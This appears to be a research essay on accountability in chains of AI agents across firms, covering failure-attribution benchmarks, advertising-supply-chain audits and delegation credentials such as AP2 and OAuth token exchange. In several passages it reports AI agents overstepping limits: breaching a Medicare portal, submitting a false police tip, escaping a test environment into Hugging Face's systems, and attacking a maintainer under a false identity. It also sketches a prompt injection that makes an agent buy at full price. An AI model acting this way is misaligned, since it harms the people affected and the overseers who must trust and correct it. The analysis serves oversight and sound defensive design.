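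In a dispute between companies, identifying the responsible agent also identifies the firm, but the best methods still name the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases. They may also name the right agent for a bad reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, identified the responsible agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed system's runs but the correct step in only 6.9%. A firm billed on the basis of such a finding could fairly object that the alleged mistake never happened.

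### One failure, three culprits

Researchers also disagree about what it means to be at fault, and in the valve order their definitions point to three different agents.

Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. Under this rule, B is at fault, because C would have offered certified valves if B had mentioned certification.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TraceElephant, makes an exception when a later step was supposed to catch the error, and blames the agent that failed to catch it. If the pump company had told A to check every quotation before B accepted it, A would be at fault.

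*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) looks for the decisive step, the first action that puts the goal out of reach. Here that step is D's, because the order could still have been cancelled until D collected the money and left the company with £800.

All three definitions are reasonable. An engineer who wants to keep this from happening again would probably start with B's summary, though adding a check at A might work faster. A firm facing a £9,200 claim will prefer a definition under which someone else is responsible.

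Experts given the same instructions still disagree about which step caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately read 289 failed runs and marked every step that contributed to the failure. They disagreed about the failure step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, they differed over whether an agent should have searched the web first or started by writing code. The paper argues that models have scored badly at this task largely because benchmarks accept only one answer, and that a model asked several times produces many of the answers experts give. This is a good defence of the models, but it gives little reason to hope that a single culprit can be identified from a log.

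Some scores may also be too high. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, always naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of the failures in their collection, the agent gave up, and by convention the label marked the point where it did so. Only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that demonstrably put the goal out of reach. Several published methods still clearly beat such simple rules on other data, so label placement alone does not explain the progress since 2025.

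### When part of the log is missing

All these benchmarks supply a log that covers every agent, but a chain of agents that spans several companies may not produce one. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of an incomplete log. They collected 220 failed runs, including everything each agent had received and written, then hid parts of the record from the model looking for the fault.

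| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| No inputs, and no description of the system | 54% | 17% |

Accuracy in identifying the step responsible for a failure fell by almost half, while accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell much less. Chen and colleagues also reviewed the original Who&When logs, which contain only what the agents wrote, and judged that at least 21% of the failures could not be reliably attributed from them.

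Even the most reduced of these logs contains something from every agent, whereas the pump company would have A's messages and B's replies but nothing that passed between B and C or between C and D. The benchmark scores therefore probably overstate what the same methods could achieve in a chain across several firms. Researchers could easily test this by deleting one or two agents' messages from the existing logs and rerunning the methods.

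### What the incidents of 2026 show

Two incidents from 2026 might look like real cases of lost responsibility. In one, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

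In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Both cases involved one company's agents, so no instruction had to pass between firms, and neither case depended on a missing record at another firm. They are evidence of late detection and reporting, which can happen even in a short chain.

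Raj and colleagues recount that an agent running on OpenAI's models exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment and then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion left evidence at both companies. Investigators recovered and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and each time they reviewed them they found evidence they had missed before. The case shows how much work it can take to follow one agent across two companies' systems, although it did not involve delegation either, because Hugging Face was the target and had not accepted a task from anyone.

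The closest real case concerns the identity of the requester. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, examined an incident involving OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run their own agents. One such agent proposed a change to a shared software project, and when the project's maintainer rejected it, the agent attacked the maintainer. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. Much like D, the maintainer could see the agent but not whoever was behind it.

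Nguyen and colleagues cite the incident to support a stronger claim, that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They applied 20 diagnostic questions to OpenClaw and found 17 of the conditions they associate with such arrangements. But the claim applies only while the arrangement stays the same. If the project had accepted code only from agents with a registered operator, the maintainer would have had somebody to complain to.

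The OpenClaw case has only one hop, from an unknown person to an agent. No public case yet seems to match the valve order, in which a condition disappeared between the agents of separate firms and cost somebody money. Such chains may still be rare, but the loss would also be hard to recognise because each firm would see only its own part of the order. The pump company might conclude that its supplier was bad.

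## Does the comparison between advertising chains and agent chains hold?

The worry that chains of AI agents will be hard to trace is based largely on an analogy with advertising, because there is no public case to draw on.

1. Advertising chains became untraceable because many firms acted at machine speed, kept incompatible private records and had little reason to share them.
2. Chains of AI agents that cross company lines have the same features.
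3. Nothing else about AI agents makes up for them.

People should therefore expect outcomes that nobody can trace, unless someone designs tracing into the chains.

The explanation of what went wrong in advertising groups together causes that were not equally harmful. Speed seems to have mattered least. Software buys millions of impressions with nobody watching, so the logs are the only evidence of what happened, but the ANA matched more than 99% of its records once firms had supplied them. Incompatible records did more harm, though PwC's data scientists eventually overcame much of the incompatibility. The worst obstacle was that firms could not or would not hand over their data. A chain of agents that exchanged only a dozen messages a day could be just as hard to trace if the firms did not share those messages.

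How well the comparison holds depends mainly on whether the firms that run agents will keep records that can be matched across firms, and whether they will have reasons to share them.

### How agents buy advertising

Some firms now use AI agents to buy and sell advertising space, which allows a direct test of the comparison. The test favours the comparison because many of the same companies are involved, with the same reasons for secrecy. Finding that these chains are easy to trace would therefore cast serious doubt on the comparison, while finding that they are hard to trace would be weaker evidence about agent chains in other areas, such as hotels or valves.

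The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an open standard for such agents and builds on MCP. Six companies, including Yahoo, PubMatic and the advertising technology firm Scope3, launched it in October 2025. Scope3's co-founder, Brian O'Kelley, also started the Agentic Advertising Organization, the non-profit that oversees the protocol.

Suppose the shoe company's agent is buying space from the newspaper's sales agent. AdCP (2026), the protocol's guide for developers, lists the messages they can exchange. The buying agent requests the available products and can include a free-text brief, such as "people training for a first marathon, nothing about crash diets". The sales agent replies with a list. The buying agent then places an order with fixed fields for the account, brand, dates and usually the budget. Later, it requests delivery figures. A whole campaign might take a few dozen messages, whereas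 an auction needs several for every impression.

A third agent, which the protocol calls a governance agent, can check the order against a plan the advertiser has given it. It approves the order, refuses it or sets conditions, and explains why. AdCP's *Interface CheckGovernanceResponse* also allows it to issue a token for the purchase. The buyer must attach the token to the order, and the seller must keep it and include it in every later check. Version 3.0 of the protocol requires the governance agent to sign the token but lets the seller skip checking the signature if it passes the token on unchanged for auditors to check. Version 3.1 requires every seller to check the signature.

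PwC had no shared code for matching records, whereas here the buyer, the seller and the governance agent would all hold the same one. But the code identifies a purchase rather than an individual impression. It also leads back to a plan that only the governance agent can look up, so an auditor would still need that agent's operator to cooperate. The plan's ID is optional on the order form, so a buyer can presumably order without using a governance agent.

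In Digiday's *Inside the debate over agentic advertising and standards*, Louisa Wong, the chief executive of the advertising software company MINT, says AdCP is a good effort but "only standardizes agent communication". She thinks someone still has to standardise the processes behind the messages and track the decisions.

### A more detailed list of authorised sellers

AdCP's counterpart to ads.txt is adagents.json, which a publisher posts on its website. According to PPC Land, O'Kelley argued in March 2026 that a publisher can use ads.txt to name an authorised seller but not to specify which part of the site that seller may sell, in which countries or until when. With adagents.json, the newspaper could let one SSP's agent sell its article pages in Britain until December and another firm's agent sell only the strip of links at the bottom. In each entry, the publisher can specify whether the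 agent sells directly, as a delegate or as an ad network, and it can also include in the file the keys a buyer needs to check an agent's signed replies.

These details help only if the buyer's software reads them. The Python code that AdCP publishes for this check downloads the file, finds the sales agent's address, and looks at a field called "properties", which lists the websites or apps the agent may sell. If that field is missing or empty, the code treats the agent as authorised for everything. But the sample file in PPC Land's article lists the sites under "property_ids" instead, so the code would treat its narrow permissions as unlimited. The code also does not check countries or dates. It may be older than those fields. Neither side would notice the error, because the check would succeed.

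A more detailed list is still only a declaration. A publisher that pastes in whatever lines its exchange sends can do the same with longer lines.

### The rival standard and its registry

IAB Tech Lab, which wrote OpenRTB, has its own programme for agents. It named the programme the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP) in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab names its agentic ad initiative AAMP*. AAMP includes a framework for running one firm's software inside another's systems, a set of protocols for agents, and a public registry of agents.

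Anthony Katsur, IAB Tech Lab's chief executive, argues in AdExchanger's *The Fastest Path To Agentic AI In Advertising Isn't Reinvention* that agents should use the industry's existing definitions. Without them, he warns, errors compound as agents pass work along, until "impression goals become budgets". His organisation owns many of those definitions, so he has an interest in agents using them, but the danger he describes is much like what happened to the word "certified" in the valve order.

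ExchangeWire's *Agentic Advertising Needs Interoperability, Standardisation, and Adoption to Thrive* (2026) suggests that the registry may be the most important part of the programme. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's Agent Registry hits 10 with Amazon* (2026) reports that the registry had ten entries on 11 March 2026. All ten were MCP servers, which offer tools to agents, and none used the A2A protocol, through which agents delegate to one another. The registry checks whether the applicant controls its web domain, whether the agent's address works, and whether the company has an ID from the industry's privacy scheme, which only PubMatic's entry had. A listing can therefore help the shoe company's agent confirm who runs a server, but not how the server behaves or whose interests it serves.

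Neither programme runs at scale yet, according to Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising platform Adform, quoted in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026). Schlosser estimates that custom connections for SSP deals take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 under a shared standard. That is a strong reason to agree on one, but *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that a dispute over standards has slowed adoption. If both programmes survive, auditors may again have to reconcile two formats. Other industries haven't agreed on a standard either. Organisations have no agreed way to verify an agent's identity, who controls it and what it may do, according to W3C's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*, which aims to fill that gap.

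Agent chains in advertising share the features that matter for this comparison. Several firms take part, each keeps its own records, and their formats are already diverging. The main exception is AdCP's token, which gives auditors the shared identifier they lacked.

### Fewer intermediaries, or new ones

Each intermediary is one more firm whose records an auditor must obtain, so agents would make tracing easier if they shortened the chain. In *A founder's note*, O'Kelley predicts that they will. He calculates that intermediaries now take 51 cents of an advertiser's dollar, with the rest going to the publisher. With agents, he expects a single platform fee of 4% to 8%.

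This is a projection by someone whose company sells such a platform. The comparison is also uneven, because the 51 cents include 15 for managing the campaign and 11 for data and verification, and the newer model includes neither cost. If an advertiser still paid 11 cents for data and verification, the publisher would get 81 to 85 cents, which would still be a large improvement if it happened.

O'Kelley's argument about small deals is more convincing. Nobody will spend two hours arranging a $500 podcast sponsorship, but an agent could do it for pennies. John Goulding of MiQ, an advertising company testing AdCP, told Digiday that his firm generally avoids buying directly from publishers because it is "too operationally clunky". Competition is also pushing down some fees. PPC Land (2026) reports that rivals of The Trade Desk charge about 1% for fixed-price deals arranged by agents, while The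 Trade Desk takes roughly 20%.

Ryan Maynard of Raptive, which represents publishers, expects new intermediaries to replace the old. In *Agentic Advertising Isn't Reducing Intermediaries. It's Just Rebuilding Them*, Maynard recalls that the average publisher ended up with more than 25 SSPs because each brought in a little extra revenue. Publishers could add sales agents for the same reason. A company that runs both buying and sales agents will be tempted to steer purchases to its own sales agents. Several platforms also want to become clearing houses that collect advertisers' money and pay publishers. Maynard thinks whoever controls payment and reporting may have more influence than whoever builds the agents.

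The available measurements don't settle the disagreement. PubMatic and the agency Butler/Till reported that a December 2025 campaign on PubMatic's agent platform produced 40% more impressions than comparable activity without agents and was 5.5 times as cost-efficient for the agency. These results come from one campaign, and PubMatic was measuring its own product.

PPC Land's *Programmatic buyers gain 13.4% CPM edge over AI agents, DataBeat finds* examines a broader comparison by the analytics company DataBeat. In May 2026, agents in DataBeat's American network paid $6.13 per thousand impressions, about 12% less than the $6.95 paid by conventional automated buyers. Agents took part in 86% fewer auctions and won 0.204% of their bidding opportunities, compared with 0.183% for conventional buyers. The agents may have chosen carefully, or they may have bought space that few others wanted.

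None of these figures measures how much of the advertisers' money reached publishers. But DataBeat took its data from SSPs, including PubMatic, so the agents it studied still bought through at least one intermediary.

The trials are small. MiQ's tests ran to five figures, and PubMatic told investors in May 2026 that it had run just over 30 fully autonomous campaigns. In June the agency WPP Media said it had begun testing a buying agent with Disney, Netflix and four other media companies, according to MediaPost's *WPP Media Unveils Prototype For New 'Buyer Agent' Standard* (2026). In October, IBC's *Call my agent* (2026) described the field as more experiment than autonomous buying. A new layer of intermediaries would probably appear only once there was enough money to attract it.

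### When agents negotiate the price

Agents may also change what there is to trace. In April 2026, IAB Tech Lab added guaranteed deals to AAMP. In these deals, a buyer and a publisher agree on price and volume in advance, without an auction. PPC Land argues that this revives the television model of selling advertising, in which the parties negotiate audience size and nobody inspects individual showings.

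In July, IAB Tech Lab added a field that records where a price came from, which is one sign of the change. According to PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices*, the field is meant to stop buying agents from making up prices when they have no real market data. Rival bidders set the price in an auction, but a negotiating agent needs evidence for its price, and that evidence may be only another firm's statement.

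PPC Land supports its argument with a survey of people who buy advertising on internet-connected televisions, 43% of whom doubt where their advertisements ran. Yet in the same survey, 57% were confident about deals made directly with publishers or with guaranteed delivery, compared with 33% for open exchanges. The survey measures confidence rather than traceability, but it gives little support to the idea that advertisements are harder to trace outside the auction. A negotiated campaign could leave an auditor with a clearer record of who agreed to what, and a poorer record of each time an advertisement was shown.

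### Who answers for an agent's mistake

Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that accountability came up repeatedly at the Agentic Advertising Organization's first annual meeting on 6 May 2026. Attendees asked who is responsible for the consequences when an agent fails, pursues the wrong goal or does mediocre work on a large scale.

Ruben Schreurs, chief executive of the media consultancy Ebiquity, asked who would be legally responsible if a buying or selling agent did something it was not supposed to. His candidates were the AI model behind the agent, whoever licenses or maintains the agent, and the exchange where the agents deal with each other. He did not mention the advertiser, which gave the agent its goal and budget, or the agency that may have chosen the agent.

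The workshops agreed more readily on a safeguard than on liability. One group's spokesperson said, "An agent shouldn't evaluate its own work." AdCP follows this principle by having a governance agent check orders that another agent proposes. The separation would be weaker if the company running the governance agent also earned a fee on every sale. Attendees also wanted audit guidelines and legal accountability structures, but Digiday reports no agreement on who would be liable.

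The timing is encouraging because questions about responsibility came earlier for agents. ISBA's members first asked for a full map of their supply chains in 2018, when automated buying was already an established business. The agents' developers and customers were asking about responsibility within seven months of AdCP's launch, when most of the campaigns were still tests.

### A bad decision leaves no missing money

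The differences between advertising and agent chains matter as much as the likenesses, and the conservation of money may be the most important. Every pound an advertiser spends has to go somewhere, so an auditor can write

advertiser's spending = fees + publisher's revenue + unexplained remainder

Even without knowing what had gone wrong, PwC could see that £15 of every £100 had no explanation, and everyone could agree on that before arguing about the cause.

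Decisions don't add up to a total as payments do. The pump company had £10,000 to spend on valves, spent £9,200 and kept £800. An auditor with all four firms' payment records would find a delta of zero, even though the company can't use any of the valves. The order lost a condition along the way, and a message doesn't have to contain every condition in the one before it. B also left out the budget, for a good reason, and in a log that omission looks the same as the mistake.

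In this respect, comparing agents with advertising is too optimistic. Advertisers had an alarming number to publish, but companies using agents could suffer the same failure for years with no sign of it in their accounts.

The contrast is limited, because advertising also has failures that leave no gap, such as advertisements shown to bots. To find these, the ANA had to define a good impression and measure each impression against that definition. An auditor of agents could similarly check, for instance, whether the valves have certificates. This works less well when an agent fails by choosing a worse option from several acceptable ones. For example, the researcher going to Lisbon may never learn that her agent passed over a cheaper hotel.

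Designers could also make conditions countable, as money is. The pump company could number its conditions and require every agent to mark each one as passed on, already met or deliberately withheld. B could then withhold the budget and say so, while the missing certification condition would show up as an unmarked number. The method would catch omissions, but not an agent that passed on "certified" as "ideally certified".

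### Free text and fixed fields

A bid request has fixed fields, and software copies most of them from one firm to the next. If a value changes on the way, as the user IDs apparently did at Colossus, an investigator who has both copies can see the change without understanding advertising. Agents, however, reinterpret what they receive. If the newspaper's sales agent answers the brief about first-time marathon runners with pages on losing weight before a race, there is no changed value to find. Somebody has to judge whether the pages count as crash dieting, and experts may disagree.

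This mostly makes agent chains harder to trace, and a protocol can only partly prevent it. AdCP mostly limits free text to the brief and uses fixed fields for the order, so a misreading is most likely at the start. Its governance agent can require an exact value in a field, which software can check, but it can also give advice without one. The governance agent also has to interpret the policy, and it may attach a confidence score to a finding. The documentation gives 0.95 for a definite violation and 0.6 for one that depends on facts still unknown.

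Katsur acknowledges that fixed fields also have a drawback. A planner's idea of the right audience rarely fits the options in a DSP, so every step of the usual process loses information. The final bid contains a price but no reason for it. Agents can pass on the reason with the request, and an investigator who obtains their messages may be able to see where the misunderstanding began. In the valve order, an investigator would learn far more from B's message to C than from a bid for a penny.

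### Chains with a single owner

The comparison with advertising's cross-company audits does not apply directly to an agent chain inside one company, because that company controls all the logs and bears much of the loss from its own agents' mistakes. If most delegation stays inside companies, the problem will be smaller than advertising's history suggests. It is unclear how much delegation stays inside companies, but the early registry listed no A2A agents, which is a small sign that delegation between companies was still rare in advertising.

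When one company owns the whole chain, tracing becomes easier mainly for that company. Google could have traced a sale through all its own tools, but publishers needed a court order to get more of the bidding data. A customer harmed by one company's agents may face the same difficulty. The agents' records would fit together, but the only firm holding them might also be the one at fault.

### Cheap logs

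An AI agent can easily keep a far more detailed record than a bidding system can. O'Kelley's note describes a governance record containing the brief, the space the agent considered, its reasons for choosing a seller, the checks and the outcome. AI could also do much of the work that took PwC's team months, such as recognising that "net_revenue" and "trackerRevenue" may mean the same thing. This difference weakens the argument more than any other, because it would make records easier both to keep and to match.

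Many companies have not taken this opportunity. IDC, a market research firm that sells advice to such companies, reports in *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026) that most enterprises cannot verify what their agents do, although more than a third have already deployed agents in finance and accounting. A commentator in MediaPost's *After 10 Years Trying To Fix Programmatic, AI Could Waste It All* (2026) writes that detailed records of what agents do in advertising are "virtually nonexistent". He adds that vendors could hide a margin in their charges for the computing behind each advertisement, which an advertiser can't check from the invoice.

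Better logs would also not remove the worst obstacle, which is getting access to them. DSPs already recorded their bids, but auditors struggled to obtain the records. Detailed agent logs may be even harder to obtain because they contain more secrets. A DSP's log shows what the shoe company paid for an impression, while B's would show the pump company's maximum price, the suppliers B considered and perhaps B's instructions for bargaining with them. Firms might well record everything their agents do and still share less than advertising firms do now.

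### Whether voluntary standards are enough

ISBA's second study suggests that voluntary standards can make chains easier to trace. PwC could match a far larger share of the records in 2022 than in 2020, even though no law required the standard letter or the list of data fields. A voluntary protocol with a shared token might do better for AI agents, because the advertising chains were not designed for audits.

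The improvement shows that rival firms can produce records that fit together, but not that a voluntary standard will make most of them do so. The firms in the study had agreed to take part, and they had far more help from PwC than the rest of the market could expect. The advertisers also had large budgets and a trade body to act for them. Large companies that buy through agents could organise in the same way, but the researcher who overpaid £30 for a hotel has no trade body, and no auditor will spend nine months tracing such a small sum.

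Voluntary standards have done worse where nobody followed up with the participants. Most of the ordinary websites that Vekaria and colleagues checked in 2022 had errors in their lists of sellers. A standard format gives firms little reason to disclose more when secrecy is profitable, and agencies' resale of their own advertising space appears to have grown since 2024.

The MediaPost commentary is more pessimistic about the whole effort because, by its figures, the share of advertising money reaching consumers rose only from 36% to 43.3% in ten years. That is poor evidence against voluntary standards. The commentary dates the 36% to 2016, but it appears to come from the ANA's 2023 study, and the index does not measure traceability.

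AdCP can require sellers to check the token in version 3.1, but it can't require anyone to use AdCP. Customers can apply some pressure by refusing to buy from sellers that don't use it, which is easiest now, while few campaigns depend on agents. Regulators have also started earlier than they did with automated auctions. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, covers how existing law applies to agents in advertising, including accountability and assurance across the supply chain. The ICO has also sent 30 questions to companies that build or deploy agents, including advertising technology firms, with answers due by 20 November 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* that the questions cover tamper-evident logs and identifiers for agents. The answers should give a better idea of how many firms already keep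 such records without being required to.

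## Proving who authorised an action

In the valve order, D, the payment agent, collected the money without knowing the certification condition or the pump company's name. A signed credential could have given D both, along with proof that the company had agreed to the purchase.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. B can prove that it is a particular firm's sourcing agent without proving that anybody allowed it to buy valves. A valid credential would show the company who authorised the payment, but the company would still have to work out whose mistake led to the wrong valves.

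An agent with a valid credential can also do harm. Suppose a supplier's web page contains hidden text telling AI agents to buy there at full price, and B obeys it (an attack known as prompt injection). The order costs £9,900, within the cap, and B's credential is genuine, so every check succeeds. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, calls it a "category error" to infer from correct cryptography that an agent is doing what it should. Cryptography can prove that the company let B spend up to £10,000, but not that B is still following the company's instructions.

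### Each grant no wider than the last

Delegation credentials rely on digital signatures. The pump company keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs a document with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the company signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

The company signs a grant that names A and sets out what A may do. A can't alter this grant, but it can sign a second one for B that refers to the first. No agent may pass on more authority than it received. The last party to act checks that every signature is valid, that each grant names the agent that signed the next one, and that no grant gives more authority than the one before it.

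| Who signs | Who receives | What the grant permits |
|---|---|---|
| Pump company | A | Buy 400 certified valves this month for at most £10,000 |
| A | B | Buy 400 certified valves this week for at most £10,000 |
| B | C | Supply 400 certified valves and charge £9,200 |
| C | D | Collect £9,200, once, for 400 certified valves |

If B leaves "certified" out of its grant to C, the grant is wider than the one B received, because it also permits uncertified valves. D could notice this by comparing the two grants, without knowing anything about valves.

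Software can easily make this comparison for prices and dates, but it is harder for words. Software can determine whether £9,200 is less than £10,000, but not whether "laboratory-tested" is stricter than "certified". According to Otsuka and colleagues, the services that would have to check such grants lack a shared vocabulary for comparing them.

Whoever checks the whole sequence also sees the £10,000 budget, which B wanted to keep from the supplier. D works for C, so D is a poor choice of checker. The pump company's bank would be a better choice, since it already knows what the company can spend and has no interest in selling valves.

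### Naming the agent as well as the user

Many agents don't have their own credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. Other organisations let an agent use an employee's login. If the pump company did this, its records would show that the purchasing manager had bought the valves, even if the agent had. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by staff at the American standards institute, warns that sharing credentials in this way makes it unclear who is accountable.

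*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent. A standard for producing them has existed for years. OAuth is the system people use when they click a button to let one app read their data in another, and IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), also known as RFC 8693, sets out how a program can swap one OAuth token for another. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes many of the internet's technical standards.)

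To make a swap, A sends an authorisation server two tokens, one identifying the pump company and one identifying itself. The server issues a new token with the company as its "subject" and A as its "actor". When B takes over the task, it can make another swap to get a token that names it as the current actor, with A nested inside as an earlier one. After two more swaps, D would hold a token naming the pump company and all four agents.

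D would then know whose money it was collecting, but the history has two weaknesses as proof. The agents don't sign it themselves, so anyone reading it has to trust the servers that wrote it. The standard also treats earlier actors as "informational only" and forbids basing access decisions on them. If the bank knows that the firm running B is fraudulent, it can see B's name in the history but can't refuse the payment for that reason without breaking the standard.

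### Three tokens and a rule that software can enforce

South and colleagues propose a more detailed credential that uses three tokens. The user's ordinary sign-in token identifies the user, and a second token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which sets limits on the agent and an expiry date. It also contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered that token.

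One of their examples shows why a description of the agent is useful. A doctor's AI agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's own credentials, so the portal gives it access to everything the doctor can see, including a video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it suggests a diagnosis without using the video and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated that the agent could not process video, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

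South and colleagues prefer to restrict which files, accounts and websites an agent can reach, because ordinary software can enforce such rules even if someone has tricked the agent. They do not trust limits written only in everyday language, since phrases such as "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts. An AI model could translate the user's instructions into access rules for the user to approve.

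A condition can also disappear during the translation. The pump company's manager might ask for certified valves and receive a draft rule that permits any valve from five suppliers. If she approves it without noticing, she will have signed a rule that allows uncertified valves.

### Google's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two signed grants, called mandates, for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may spend and goes to the firms that handle the money. A mandate is "open" while it only sets limits, and "closed" once it refers to a particular purchase.

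Suppose A buys the valves directly from a supplier while nobody at the pump company is watching. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps in such a purchase.

1. A manager reviews the limits on a screen that no AI model controls, and signs two open mandates. One lists the acceptable valves and suppliers, and the other sets the £10,000 cap. Both contain A's public key, so other agents can't use them.
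2. A chooses 400 valves, and the supplier signs a checkout listing the goods and the price.
3. A signs two closed mandates, each containing a hash of that checkout.
4. The firm that holds the company's payment details compares the price with the cap and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The supplier compares the goods with the company's list, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
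6. The supplier and the payment processor send A signed receipts.

This largely solves the problem of the secret budget, because A shows each firm only the limits it needs to check. The supplier doesn't have to see the £10,000 unless it processes its own payments.

AP2 defines two kinds of limit for the checkout mandate, a list of allowed sellers and a list of allowed products with quantities. The pump company would therefore have to list the product codes of valves it already knew to be certified, rather than just write "certified". Developers can add new kinds of limit, but each needs an exact procedure for testing whether a purchase meets it. A supplier that doubts whether it can meet a request can also insist that someone at the pump company confirm the request.

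The supplier is an odd choice to check the goods because it profits from the sale. If it ignored the list, the payment might still go through. But the company would have signed evidence of what it had authorised and what the supplier had sold, without having to ask B and C for their copies of a message.

AP2 does not yet cover the valve order as it happened. According to its specification, passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another is possible in principle but "outside the scope of the current specification". The pump company could perhaps avoid this problem by putting B's key in the mandates from the start, but it would need to know in advance that A would choose B.

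### What the credentials would catch

Suppose all four firms adopted delegation credentials and the pump company's bank checked the whole sequence before paying.

| What goes wrong | Would the check stop it? |
|---|---|
| D tries to collect £10,001 | Yes, because the charge exceeds the cap |
| B gives C a grant for £12,000 | Yes, because B received only £10,000 |
| B leaves "certified" out of its grant to C | Yes, if the bank's software can compare conditions as well as prices |
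| B places two orders at £9,200 each | Only if somebody keeps a running total |
| The supplier describes uncertified valves as certified | No, because the bank sees only the description |
| The company never writes "certified" into its own grant | No, because every later grant agrees with the first |

The two orders of £9,200 show how a credential can fail to prevent overspending, even though that is what it should do best. Each order is within the £10,000 limit, and if two sellers check at the same moment, both will find the full amount available. Under AP2, the shopping agent should not reuse an open mandate unless the seller or payment firm has rejected the previous attempt, but this relies partly on the agent to comply. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a more reliable method. The system would set aside £9,200 from the total before issuing a single-use credential, leaving only £800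 for the second order.

This repair is not possible for a condition the company never wrote down. If the manager mentions certification to A in conversation but leaves it out of the signed grant, uncertified valves will pass every check. Besanson calls a system with this kind of gap "auditable against the wrong specification". The credentials might even hurt the company in a dispute, because the supplier could produce signed proof that it delivered what the company authorised.

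### Proof across repeated delegation

Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no deployed protocol could prove which person had authorised an agent's action at the third or fourth hop. If the company's instruction to A counts as the first hop, D collects the money at the fourth, so their conclusion applies to the valve order.

Newer protocols and drafts don't change this conclusion. AP2 doesn't cover delegation between agents, and token exchange can list earlier agents but provides no proof from them. The closest candidate is a June 2026 proposal, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Using the example of a chain from A to B to C to D, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for extending or checking the list of actors at each exchange.

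In the simpler version of the scheme, the authorisation servers vouch for the list. In the stronger version, each agent signs a proof of its own step, and a running fingerprint ties that proof to the earlier ones, so nobody could remove B from the history without detection. An agent that receives a task can also sign an acknowledgement of responsibility for that hop.

Even the stronger version would prove only which agents took part. Prasad and colleagues exclude the content of requests and the applicable business rules, so an order could carry a complete set of signatures even if B had dropped the certification from it. The proposal is still a draft by individuals and expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it.

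*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a broader draft that has got further, explains how to combine existing standards so that every agent has its own identifier, short-lived credentials and tokens that work across companies. Otsuka and colleagues had found only a "TODO" note in its security section. The July version has two short paragraphs there, which mostly refer readers to other standards. By September, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's status page. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it.

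Kasselman and colleagues' draft does not cover how to turn an agent's "mission", usually an instruction in ordinary language, into a list of permissions. It therefore would not stop the pump company's manager from approving a rule that left out the word "certified".

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic problem. Different kinds of token still don't represent an agent acting for someone else in a consistent way. Several drafts overlap, so firms that adopt one early may have to change later.

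American government work is at an earlier stage. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper in February 2026. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks questions as basic as what information an agent's identity should include, whether the identity should last longer than one task, and how to revoke an agent's keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference notice that also mentions a planned demonstration project. In November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments and described even a draft project plan as a future step. (The page uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".)

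The survey's conclusion therefore still fits the public standards. A group of companies might have built a better private system that a review of published material could miss. Otsuka and colleagues mention that the company Block uses several of the underlying identity standards in production. That is good evidence that those standards work, but not that anyone has used them to prove authorisation across four firms.

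### Stolen keys and blank cheques

One risk of credentials is theft, because anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. NIST's staff note that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who found the pump company's payment token in D's log could spend the remaining £800.

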